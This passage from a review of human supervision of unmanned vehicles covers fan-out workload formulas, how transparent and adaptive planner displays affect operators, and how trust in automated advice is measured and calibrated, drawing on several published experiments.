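Everything a planner shows takes time to read. A goal, a reason, a forecast, a limit and a confidence label might each help with one vehicle, but reading them all could leave the operator too little time for the others. A simple formula from human-robot interaction research, called fan-out, gives a rough idea of this effect.

### The attention budget

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, the period a vehicle can safely go without attention, and from the effort of each interaction. If the effort is measured as time, the formula is:

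vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 90. The formula gives four vehicles, because the operator can attend to three others for 30 seconds each before the first needs attention again. If a fuller display adds five seconds of reading to every interaction, the result drops to 90/35 + 1, or about 3.6.

The display could still be worthwhile if it lengthened the neglect time. An operator who understands why the boat keeps stopping might give it a better route, so that it runs longer without help. To keep the team at four, the extra five seconds of reading would have to lengthen the neglect time by 15 seconds, from 90 to 105. In a team of 12, they would have to lengthen it by 55 seconds. The same line of text may therefore be worth showing to an operator with two vehicles but not to one with a dozen.

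Olsen and Goodrich warn against improving one of the two quantities in a way that worsens the other. A robot that accepted orders in formal logic might work alone for much longer, but the operator could spend so long writing the orders that the gain disappeared. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the team grows, because the operator has more to remember.

Reading time is hard to measure directly, since an observer cannot tell whether an operator looking at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. Another option is to give them a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and see how much of it they finish. Designers could use either method to compare two displays.

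### What the formula leaves out

Nehme and Cummings list three assumptions behind the formula. Vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always turns to the vehicle that needs it. The formula also treats all vehicles as identical, and it does not measure how well the overall mission is going.

In practice, a boat may wait while the operator works out a new route for it, while the operator is busy with the aircraft, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Nehme and Cummings give a version of the formula that adds the last two waits to the interaction time. If the boat waits ten seconds while the operator is busy with the aircraft and five seconds unnoticed, the example becomes 90/45 + 1, and the operator can manage three vehicles instead of four.

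The biggest problem may be that operators don't notice when a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated identical aircraft in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* and found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. The prediction still fell by 36% when the automation was capable enough that the operator only handled exceptions. A plain signal that a vehicle needs help might therefore save more time than a detailed account of its reasoning.

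Extra reading can also keep vehicles waiting longer. In an experiment reported in *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. Adding five seconds of reading to each interaction could therefore delay the team by more than five seconds each time.

The basic formula also leaves out what the operator believes. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle, and that the error grows as the operator's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability.

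Their distinction strengthens the case for disclosing capability. Suppose the boat can work alone for 90 seconds but the operator trusts it for only 60. By the simple formula, the operator can manage three vehicles (60/30 + 1). A display that convinced the operator to wait the full 90 seconds would raise this to 3.6, even if it took five seconds to read. An operator who already had the right estimate would spend those five seconds for no benefit. An operator who expected the boat to manage for 120 seconds would return 30 seconds late.

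Not everyone agrees that fan-out is too optimistic. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and its size also depended on the order in which the human served the robots. Those simulations may describe what is possible with good scheduling, while Perkins and colleagues' model allows for an operator who misjudges the robots. In either case, the fan-out formula is better for comparing displays than for deciding how many vehicles to assign to one operator.

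### Unlike vehicles

For a mixed team, a designer can work out how much of the operator's time each vehicle takes and add up the shares. Olsen and Goodrich define this share as interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. The table applies this formula to the neglect times that Nehme and Cummings assumed in their simulation, where each interaction took about ten seconds, and then adds five seconds of reading.

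| Vehicle and task | Neglect time | Share of attention at 10 seconds per interaction | Share at 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface vessel taking pictures | 30 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Aircraft taking pictures | 60 seconds | 14% | 20% |
| Aircraft relaying communications | 120 seconds | 8% | 11% |
| Whole team | | 47% | 64% |

The extra reading adds the most time for the vessel, because the operator returns to it most often. A long explanation is more practical for the relay aircraft. These totals leave out waiting and the time an operator needs to readjust when switching between different kinds of vehicles, so the real totals would be higher.

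Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested the effects of the number and mix of agents in an experiment with human participants. They used two kinds of automation. One recommended unmanned vehicles for tasks and was based on the assistant in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues. The other kept a vessel on a set path, and participants judged from four readings whether to leave it alone, watch it or take over.

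Twelve undergraduates worked with one system at a time or two at once, and the systems were either of the same kind or of different kinds. The total number of tasks stayed the same. The students rated their workload at 48 out of 100 with two systems at once, compared with 40 with one. With two, they also rated their awareness of the situation much lower and said it was harder to keep track of what the automation was doing.

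Whether the systems were alike mattered less than how many there were. Mixing different systems raised the workload rating from about 43 to 45. It lowered awareness only when students had to monitor both systems at the same time, which suggests that the difficulty is keeping two different systems in mind at once. But the study had only twelve students, and they rated their own awareness. None had more than two systems at once, so the results are little help in predicting how workload would grow in a team of a dozen.

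In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 22 students either a sparse or a more transparent version of each system. The sparse assistant gave only its recommendation, while the fuller one also showed how it calculated two of the scores. The sparse vessel display marked abnormal readings, and the fuller one helped diagnose them. With the fuller displays, students got about 82% of tasks right instead of 75%, rated their workload at 36 instead of 42, and reported better awareness.

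The improvement was about the same whether the systems were alike or different, roughly one more correct answer in 16 tasks. The published accuracy figures combine accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice, so the students may have answered more tasks correctly without catching more errors, as happened in several of the Australian experiments.

### How often to offer a new plan

A planner can also overload the operator by revising its plan too often. If each plan takes 15 seconds to review, a new plan every two minutes uses an eighth of the operator's time, and one every 30 seconds uses half.

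Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning with people supervising a simulated network of different types of vehicles. The planning software prompted them at set intervals to consider a new plan, but they could also ask for one at any time (Clare et al., 2012, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*). Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worsen the whole system's performance.

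Operators who ignored the prompts and frequently demanded new plans on their own initiative performed poorly. Operators with video game experience tended to work with the prompts more, and they did better. This does not prove that following the prompts improved performance, because some operators may have asked for new plans when they were already in trouble.

In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) let operators set the interval between prompts to replan. Most changed it, and they tended towards the same intervals wherever they had started. But the starting interval still affected how the mission went, so the designer's default mattered even though operators could override it.

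No single replanning rate was best for every task. With more frequent replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. A coastal search for a moving person might need more frequent plans than a search for someone stuck in a cove. A simple alternative to a fixed interval would be to interrupt the operator only when a new plan is better by some minimum amount. The operator would then review a plan that avoids a six-minute squall, but perhaps not one that saves 20 seconds.

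### Other tasks and short deadlines

The Australian experiments so far suggest that a transparent planner does not protect operators' judgement when they are busy, although doing so would make it especially valuable. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in their 2023 study, greater transparency did not offset the accuracy people lost when they also had to do other tasks manually.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in a vehicle-selection task. With less time, people used the automated planner's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent planner improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

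People still did better with the information on the whole, so this is not an argument for removing it when time is short. But operators need time to check the planner's bars against the map, whatever display they use. In the 2024 experiment on confidence labels, students had up to 25 seconds and took 10 to 12 seconds on average to make a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of those decisions short.

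Designers who expect such deadlines will probably have to reduce the amount of checking required. On the coast, an operator who had heard about the squall could read "weather on route: none included" in a second or two and see what was wrong.

### Why more information can mean less work

The fan-out formula treats reading as a burden, yet people often rate their workload lower with a fuller display. Students did so in both the pooled Australian experiments and Xu and colleagues' study.

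The most likely reason is that the display saves them some work. Xu and colleagues gave students the formulas for the assistant's scores with both displays, but only the fuller one showed the calculations. If the five seconds of reading in the earlier example replaced ten seconds of arithmetic, the interaction would get shorter and fan-out would rise.

Too little information can also leave people stuck. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, had people search buildings for gunmen with the help of a simulated robot, which looked inside first and recommended light or heavy armour. The robot used one of three displays:

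- The low-transparency display gave only the robot's finding and its recommendation.
- The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected.
- The high one also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

Akash and colleagues estimated workload from response times. When people were already under a high workload, the medium display was more likely than the low one to reduce it. The researchers suggest that the low display confused people, who then needed more time and effort to decide. The high display was the most likely to keep workload high, presumably because people had to inspect seven pictures, which gave them more evidence to work through instead of summarizing it as the bar did.

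People may also rate their workload as low because the display has led them to stop checking. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people with the more transparent planner paid for fewer checks and were no more accurate. Lower workload ratings are therefore an improvement only if people still catch the planner's errors. Some added information also creates work without replacing any, as showing a report's age without explanation may have done in the convoy experiments.

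### Four ways to control the detail

If detail helps with some decisions and wastes time on others, the amount shown could vary by decision. The designer, the operator or the software may set the amount.

| Policy | Who decides what appears | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed display | The designer, once | The operator always knows where to look | Easy decisions come with as much to read as hard ones |
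| Information on request | The operator, case by case | Easy decisions can stay quick | The operator has to recognize when more is needed |
| Fixed sequence of screens | The designer, in a set order | The operator sees every item before deciding | Every decision takes longer |
| Adaptive display | The software, from the operator's behaviour | The operator does not have to ask | The software may misread the operator |

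An operator who asks for the planner's reasons presumably expects them to be useful, and may study them more carefully than one who gets them automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues expected information on request to improve decisions, and perhaps even to help people reject bad advice, which fixed displays had largely failed to do. They tested this in two experiments, reported in a 2025 paper.

In the experiment with a six-second preview before each mission, 73 students rated how hard the mission looked from the preview, on a scale of 1 to 10. They then chose between the sparser and the fuller display in one block of 50 missions, while the computer chose for them in the other block.

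Students asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions. They chose it more often when the mission looked hard. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 for missions where they chose the fuller display and 3.9 where they chose the sparser one. Risk made no significant difference to their choice. They chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

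The experiment with 88 students had no preview. The sparser display appeared by default, and students could click for the fuller one at any point in the mission. They did so on 43% of missions. Individuals differed enormously in both experiments:

| | 73 students | 88 students |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Never chose it | 12 students | 21 students |
| Always chose it | 4 students | 12 students |
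| Sometimes chose it | 57 students | 55 students |

Being able to choose the display did not make students better at telling good advice from bad in either experiment. They accepted more good advice than with the sparser display alone, but no more than with the fuller one. They also did not reject significantly more bad advice than with either fixed display.

Having to choose a display may also add slightly to operators' workload. In the experiment with the preview, students rated their workload higher when they had to choose, even though that block was half as long as the one with no choice. The other experiment, which measured workload after every mission, found no significant difference. Clicking for information when needed is probably less of a burden than having to choose a display before every decision.

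Students in a pilot study had been reluctant to use the fuller display, so Tatasciore and colleagues made asking for it as easy as they could. It appeared at once and did not clutter the screen. They put the low rates of asking down mainly to a wish to avoid effort, and add that people may not be good at judging how hard a mission is or how well they will do without help.

The choices may also have failed to help because a mission can look easy and still come with bad advice. Most students who used the fuller display said they chose it when a mission looked difficult, for example because two scores had equal weights or several factors lay on the routes. But if the planner overlooks the only rain on the map, the weights give the student no reason to ask for its calculations. A signal that the planner is likely to be wrong might guide requests better than a sense of difficulty, although it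 would fail if the planner did not detect the problem.

Tatasciore and colleagues could not tell whether students requested the fuller display too rarely. They did not compare accuracy with and without it, because students chose it for the harder missions and differed so much in how often they used it. They suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on each person's past results. They also expect people to request the fuller display more often when the planner is less reliable than the one they tested.

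The fixed displays in these experiments also had similar effects on judgement, so choosing between them could make little difference. The results therefore give designers no reason to expect that providing information on request will improve decisions, but they do not show that it makes decisions worse.

In an earlier, more encouraging study described by Tatasciore and colleagues, one group in an unmanned-vehicle task could request transparency information as needed, while another had to step through all of it in a fixed order. The group that could choose asked for high transparency on 68% of trials. It decided faster and trusted the automation more than the other group, with similar accuracy.

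The alternative in that study made people go through every screen, so requests were almost certain to save some time. The result supports requests over a compulsory sequence, but it does not show that they are better than a good fixed display. A sequence might still suit rare, irreversible decisions, such as sending a vehicle where it cannot be recovered, because a few more seconds would matter less than an overlooked constraint. An operator with half a minute and several other vehicles to manage would seldom have time for it.

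### A display that adapts to the operator

An adaptive display estimates the operator's condition and sets the level of detail to suit, so the operator does not have to judge when more information is needed. Akash and colleagues built such a system for their building searches, and it shows the assumptions such software requires.

Each mission had 15 buildings, half of them likely to contain gunmen. Searching a building took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to an injury. The robot's advice was right 70% of the time. The researchers first collected data online from people who used each of the three displays for a whole mission, and kept the results of 196 participants.

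They used the data to fit a partially observable Markov decision process, a type of model for choosing actions when the important facts are hidden and have to be inferred. It has four main parts:

| Part of the model | In the building searches |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | The person's trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The robot's advice, whether its last advice was right, and the display (low, medium or high transparency) |
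| Observations | Whether the person follows the advice, and how long the decision takes |
| Objective | To lose as little time as possible to wrong choices and slow responses |

The software controls only the display. The other two "actions" depend on the building and on the robot's performance, but the model includes them because they also affect trust and workload.

After each decision, the software updates its estimate of the person's trust and workload. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice about 98% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. The model starts with an 87% chance that trust is high. If the person then rejects a recommendation, that chance drops to about 13%, ignoring any change in trust caused by the recommendation itself. The software similarly infers workload from response time. A response faster than about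 1.2 seconds suggests low workload, and a much slower one suggests high workload.

The software then picks the display with the best expected result over the current and future decisions, giving later ones less weight. The score for each decision is:

score = w × (score for the choice) + (1 − w) × (score for the response time)

Both scores are negative and measured in seconds. The score for the choice is −3 for light armour in a safe building, −7 for heavy armour in any building, and −23 for light armour with gunmen present. The weight w represents how much the designer values correct choices compared with quick ones. When w is 0.5, the two kinds of lost time count equally.

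The best display depends on the advice because of the time penalties. When the robot recommends light armour, the average penalty for following the advice is nine seconds (70% of 3 plus 30% of 23), whereas the penalty for heavy armour is always seven. A person with no other evidence should therefore reject the advice, even though it is right 70% of the time. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the penalty is seven seconds for accepting and an average of 17 for rejecting, so trusting the robot too much is dangerous only when it recommends light armour.

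When the robot recommended light armour to someone who probably trusted it, the software tended to show more so that the person could spot a mistake. When the robot recommended heavy armour and the weight w was 0.5, the software used low or medium transparency, whichever was more likely to build or keep trust without adding to workload. At that weight, it never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. When w was 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them if the person very probably had high trust.

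Akash and colleagues tested these policies with two new online groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions. Among the fixed displays, high transparency led to the best choices but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between low and high transparency on both measures. With w at 0.91, people made better choices than with the medium display but took longer. Raising w brought the results closer to those of the high display.

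So the method let designers trade accuracy for speed, but no policy was best at both. The test also didn't compare the adaptive policy with one that showed the thermal images just as often but for randomly chosen buildings. The random policy's results might also have fallen between those of the fixed displays, so the test couldn't show whether adapting to the person was useful.

The software's estimates of trust and workload are also open to question, because it inferred them only from acceptance and response time. Someone who studied the thermal images for four seconds and correctly rejected the advice would look distrustful and overloaded, even though they were using the display as intended. The researchers acknowledge that they modelled trust and workload as independent, although each may affect the other. They also fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a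 mission, whereas the adaptive policy sometimes switched displays rapidly.

An operator with several vehicles would be harder to model. A slow response to a recommendation about the boat might mean that the recommendation was confusing, or only that the aircraft needed attention then. Akash and colleagues tested one robot on one task and say that each new setting would need new data.

Changing the display also makes missing information harder to interpret. If software hid the weather symbols in the vehicle-selection task whenever the operator seemed busy, a missing symbol might mean either that the planner had not accounted for the squall or that the software had hidden the symbol.

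## Trust and reliance

The adaptive display in the building searches treated anyone who followed the robot's advice as probably trusting it. But an operator may follow advice they distrust because they have no time to check it, or reject advice from a planner they rate highly because they have just heard about a squall. Three things therefore need separate measurements:

- *Rated trust* is what people report about the automation in a questionnaire.
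- *Reliance* is what they do, such as accepting a recommendation or checking it first.
- *Calibration* is how well their reliance follows the automation's performance from case to case.

Chen and colleagues also separate reliance from compliance. An operator has high reliance if they consult few sources besides the agent, and high compliance if they usually adopt its plan. Someone who usually accepts the boat the agent recommends, but checks the radar and the camera picture first, has high compliance but low reliance. Counting accepted recommendations would not distinguish this operator from one who accepts them without checking.

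*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often use such counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two ideas differ. Under one definition it cites, trust is appropriate when it results from the system's trustworthiness. An operator who accepts good advice because the screen looks professional would score well on such counts without meeting that definition, and would probably keep accepting advice if the planner got worse.

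Questionnaires have a different weakness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, notes that many researchers still ask for one general trust rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants gave the highly reliable planner an average trust rating of 3.14 out of 5. That rating does not show whether they trusted the planner too much or too little, because no point on the scale corresponds to being right 90% of the time, as the planner was.

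### More trust and worse judgement

Suppose 80 of a planner's 100 recommendations are correct. Its designers add a polished chart showing the reasons for each recommendation, but the chart omits the weather whenever the planner fails to account for it. Operators like the chart and become more willing to accept any recommendation the planner makes.

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
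| Rated trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Incorrect advice rejected (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.56 | 1.12 |

Calibration is much worse with the chart, even though rated trust rises and the number of right decisions stays the same. Without the chart, operators accept 85% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, a difference of 55 percentage points. With it, they accept 95% and 70%, a difference of 25 points. A study that reported only rated trust and the number of right decisions would make the chart look like an improvement.

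These figures are invented, but something similar happened in the first convoy experiment. People who saw the age of RoboLeader's reports gave it higher trust ratings than people who saw only its reasons, yet they accepted more than twice as many of its bad recommendations.

### Why transparency should sometimes lower trust

Chen and colleagues, who devised the SAT model, argue that transparency should make operators' trust match the machine's reliability. A transparent display helps operators understand how the machine performs, including where it fails. Their trust should then be low for an unreliable machine, moderate for a somewhat unreliable one and high for a perfectly reliable one, and they should accept or override its suggestions accordingly.

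On this argument, whether trust should rise or fall depends on where it started. An operator who believes that a planner is right 95% of the time should trust it less on learning that the true figure is 75%, while one who believed it was right half the time should trust it more. Researchers who study a single planner therefore cannot tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement unless they know what operators believed beforehand. A better test would use a good planner and a bad one, and check whether the fuller display widens the gap between operators' trust in the good one and their trust in the bad one.

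In a later study from the same laboratory, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) hypothesized that transparency would raise trust, though they also quoted the advice that appropriate trust matters more than higher trust. They divided 45 students into three groups to monitor a simulated robot. One group saw the robot's current status, the second also saw its reasoning, and the third saw its status, reasoning and predictions. On one of three trust questionnaires, trust rose significantly between the start and end of the experiment, but only in the group that saw reasoning without predictions.

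Boyce and colleagues concluded that transparent displays could improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. However, the groups' answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly, and the students had no advice to accept or reject. The experiment compared displays without varying the robot's reliability, so it could not show whether the added trust was deserved. The base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues could not show this either, because trust in the planner's suggestions rose although the planner was wrong equally often with every display.

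The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues comes closer to a proper test because it varied both reliability and transparency. Average trust was 3.14 for the planner that was right 90% of the time and 2.30 for the one that was right 65% of the time, and the fuller display made no significant difference to trust in either. This supports neither the researchers' expectation that the fuller display would protect trust in the less reliable planner nor Chen and colleagues' argument, which implies nearly the opposite. The gap between the planners was slightly wider with the fuller display (1.27 standard deviations instead of 1.07), which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

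Participants learned after every mission whether the planner had been right, so the fuller display added little information about the planner's reliability. Transparency might affect trust more without this feedback.

Gegoff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency improved "trust calibration". They base this on how consistently participants accepted good advice from the two planners, not on the trust ratings. Calibration also requires rejecting bad advice, which this measure doesn't cover.

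In an earlier experiment on a simulated swarm, the automation was right 70% or 90% of the time. Transparency increased trust and helped people use the advice more accurately, and these effects did not depend on reliability. On a simple reading of Chen and colleagues' argument, trust in the 70% version should have risen less than trust in the 90% version, or fallen.

A planner that shows how it reached its advice may still deserve more trust than an equally reliable one that does not, because its mistakes are easier to catch. This justifies the higher ratings only if people do catch those mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with advice, which would raise trust ratings without that justification.

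### Errors against explanations

*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) tested whether extra explanation would preserve trust in a robot that made mistakes. While looking out for targets, participants watched simulated squads of soldiers cross a training course with the Autonomous Squad Member, the small ground robot from earlier Army research. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood an event and responded wrongly.

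*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (Army Research Laboratory, 2019) reports that a robot's reliability affected people's trust in it and their opinion of it, and appeared to matter more than its transparency. Neither affected workload, situation awareness or how many targets people detected. People who had seen the robot make an error continued to rate it as less reliable even when it made no more. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own assessments of the robot. People also found the unreliable robot less likable, intelligent and safe.

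The robot in the study always gave its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions. The study found that errors mattered more than this added reasoning, but it did not test a robot that gave no explanation. The Army Research Laboratory also reports that greater transparency improved trust, but only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

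A lasting loss of trust after an error may be reasonable. Suppose an operator has seen a robot handle ten events correctly and estimates its reliability with a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimate is 11 out of 12, or 92%. One error lowers it to 85% (11 out of 13), and after ten more successes it is still only 91% (21 out of 23). To show that operators overreacted, researchers would have to compare the operators' trust ratings with an estimate like this. A further explanation should not restore trust unless it gives operators a reason to expect fewer errors.

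Explaining a failure could limit the loss of trust to the conditions that caused it. If a robot failed because mist interfered with its camera, the operator should trust it less in mist and about as much as before in clear weather. A single trust rating at the end of a mission would average trust across both conditions and hide this benefit.

### An explanation that turned out to be wrong

In *The Journey or the Destination* (2024), Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues studied a robot that left its planned route without asking. At the Dutch research institute TNO, 82 people, mostly students, each followed a four-legged robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies from a helicopter. On the way, they counted barrels that might contain bombs. The robot kept to the plan in a training mission and crossed a river by a bridge, but in the main mission it turned off the route before the river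 came into view.

For half of the participants, a synthetic voice explained that the robot had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. The rest heard nothing. Half of each group then read that the shortcut had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early. The others read that the riverbed had not fully dried, quicksand had blocked the way, and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale before and after it changed course, shortly before the outcome and after the outcome. When the robot changed course, ratings stayed stable with the explanation but fell without it, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. After the outcome, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Failure lowered trust by about as much with the explanation as without it, although the researchers had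 expected the explanation to soften the effect. Workload and counting accuracy did not differ significantly between the people who heard the robot's messages and those who did not.

The experiment by Kox and colleagues shows that an explanation can maintain trust, but not that it improves calibration. They see transparency as a way to foster trust and prevent people from losing it through misunderstanding. This holds for the missions in which the shortcut worked, where people lost trust in a silent robot that deserved it. But the explanation also preserved trust in the robot that was leading its team into quicksand. The two robots that explained themselves gave the same reason with the same assurance, so people could not tell which one was mistaken.

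Even after the outcome, people who heard the explanation and failed did not rate the robot significantly lower than people who heard nothing and succeeded (p = 0.138). With only about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference.

The robot that explained itself spoke while the other stayed silent, so the voice itself might have helped. Kox and colleagues doubt this, because the robot's routine messages in the training mission had no effect on trust. A bigger limitation for operators is that participants had to stay close to the robot and could not refuse the detour, so the study measured what they thought of the robot but not whether they would choose to rely on it. An operator supervising several vehicles could have stopped the robot and asked for a picture of the riverbed.

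### Compliments and criticism

A planner's manner might also affect trust. If the operator chooses first, the planner can compliment the choice when it agrees and criticize it when it disagrees. How often each kind of comment is right matters for the decision, not how pleasant it is to read.

Suppose the operator chooses correctly between two vehicles on 84% of missions, the planner does so on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 67 missions out of 100, and the operator is right on 63 of those, so the planner's compliments are justified 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 33, and the planner is right on 12 of those, so its criticism is justified about 36% of the time. This operator should usually keep a choice the planner has criticized, unless a check turns up a mistake. If the operator were less accurate than the planner, the criticism would be right more often than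 not.

Praise from the planner is less reliable when the planner and the operator make the same mistakes. If neither has information about a squall that makes the aircraft a poor choice, the planner will praise the operator for choosing it. To test whether praise or criticism has any effect beyond conveying agreement or disagreement, researchers could compare it with a neutral message such as "the planner also chose the boat". They would need to count separately how often operators change right choices and wrong ones, since friendlier messages could raise trust ratings without helping anyone correct a mistake.

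### Warnings about too much trust

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft tested software that told people to check the display carefully whenever they trusted the automation too much or too little. This did not make people more accurate.

The feedback also did not increase the benefit of the fuller display. It should have if people had the evidence in front of them and only needed a reminder to study it. Perhaps they were already trying to check, or did not know where to look, since a message to be careful does not point them to a specific problem such as the rain symbol missing from the aircraft's bar.

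*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports a drone experiment in which a warning changed participants' behaviour. Okamura and Yamada defined over-trust as letting the drone inspect the road when the person would do better. In bad weather, the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, while people who inspected the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time. The software warned participants when they chose the drone's inspection and had also done so at at least one of the two previous checkpoints.

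| In bad weather | No warning (28 people) | Written warning (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections people did themselves | 22% | 63% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections | 60% | 72% |

The differences in the first two rows are significant. The improvement in correct inspections is only a trend, because accuracy did not differ significantly across the experiment's five groups (p = 0.18). Three of those groups received other kinds of warning.

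The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", was no more detailed than an instruction to check carefully. But participants had only one alternative, and it was much better than the drone. They just had to stop using the drone until the weather improved, not find a particular mistake. In the vehicle-selection task, the planner was right on some missions and wrong on others, so people had to judge each recommendation separately.

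The drone's warnings were also well founded because the researchers controlled the weather and designed the task so that people would outperform the drone in bad weather. Software used outside an experiment would need to estimate both its own accuracy and the operator's.

General warnings can also make people reject good advice along with bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice, each meant to discourage uncritical use. Participants answered each question alone, saw the advice and then answered again. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so asking them whether they are sure may be a poor safeguard.

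Suppose a planner is right on 80 missions out of 100, and a warning lowers operators' acceptance of its advice by ten percentage points, whether the advice is good or bad. Operators then reject two more of the 20 bad recommendations, but also eight more of the 80 good ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting bad advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That could be true when a vehicle and the rescued passengers it carries are at risk, but not when a mistake causes only a three-minute delay.

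Warnings are most promising when the automation has become worse than an available alternative and the software can detect the change. When a planner is usually right but makes occasional errors, the operator needs a message that helps locate the fault, such as a note that the planner did not account for weather on the route.

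## How far the experiments apply to real operations

A working control station differs from the vehicle-selection experiments in several ways. Some of the differences would probably make a transparent display more useful than it looked in the laboratory, and others less useful:

| | Typical experiment | Working control station | Probable change in the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Student with brief training | Trained crew member | Unclear: experts can use a display better but may need it less |
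| Options | Two vehicles | Many vehicles and routes | Larger, because nobody can work out the best plan unaided |
| Missions | Separate | Overlapping, with vehicles already under way | Larger for intent, smaller for detailed reasons |
| Feedback | Immediate and complete | Late, partial or absent | Unclear |
| Planner errors | 10% to 40% of recommendations | Rare, if the planner is fit for use | Smaller |
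| Other information | Accurate | Sometimes late or wrong | Smaller, because operators have less to check the planner against |
| Cost of a mistake | A few points or a small bonus | A vehicle or a life | Larger, if it makes operators check more |

The rarity of errors probably matters most. Suppose a fuller display takes three more seconds to read and raises the share of bad recommendations that operators reject from 70% to 75%. If the planner is wrong in 20 of every 100 decisions, operators catch one more error per 100 decisions and spend five more minutes reading. If it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, they catch one more error per 20,000 decisions and spend nearly 17 more hours reading. The extra reading could still be worthwhile if the error would have sunk a boat with passengers aboard.

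The five-point improvement might also shrink, because people check a reliable planner less. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow. The forecasts were 70% or 90% reliable, and some people also saw the raw data behind them. The data tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable.

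Operators who rarely see the result of a decision may depend on the display to learn how good the planner is, but they would also be slower to learn which parts of the display deserve attention. Limited feedback could therefore make the display more or less useful.

When missions overlap, an operator may have to join a situation halfway through, which the laboratory tasks mostly leave out. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe two kinds of operator who supervise ships from shore. One assesses incoming information and decides whether to take over, while the other stays on standby until the ship signals for help. The review finds that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. A standby operator who takes over a ship needs to learn its goal, its next action and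 what has gone wrong before a ranking of alternative plans is useful.

### Pooled results from other kinds of work

The most favourable evidence from outside vehicle control comes from a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which statistically pooled earlier studies. Short gives its estimates of the effects of adding or increasing transparency. On the usual scale, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

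| | All tasks | Routine tasks | Recovery when automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

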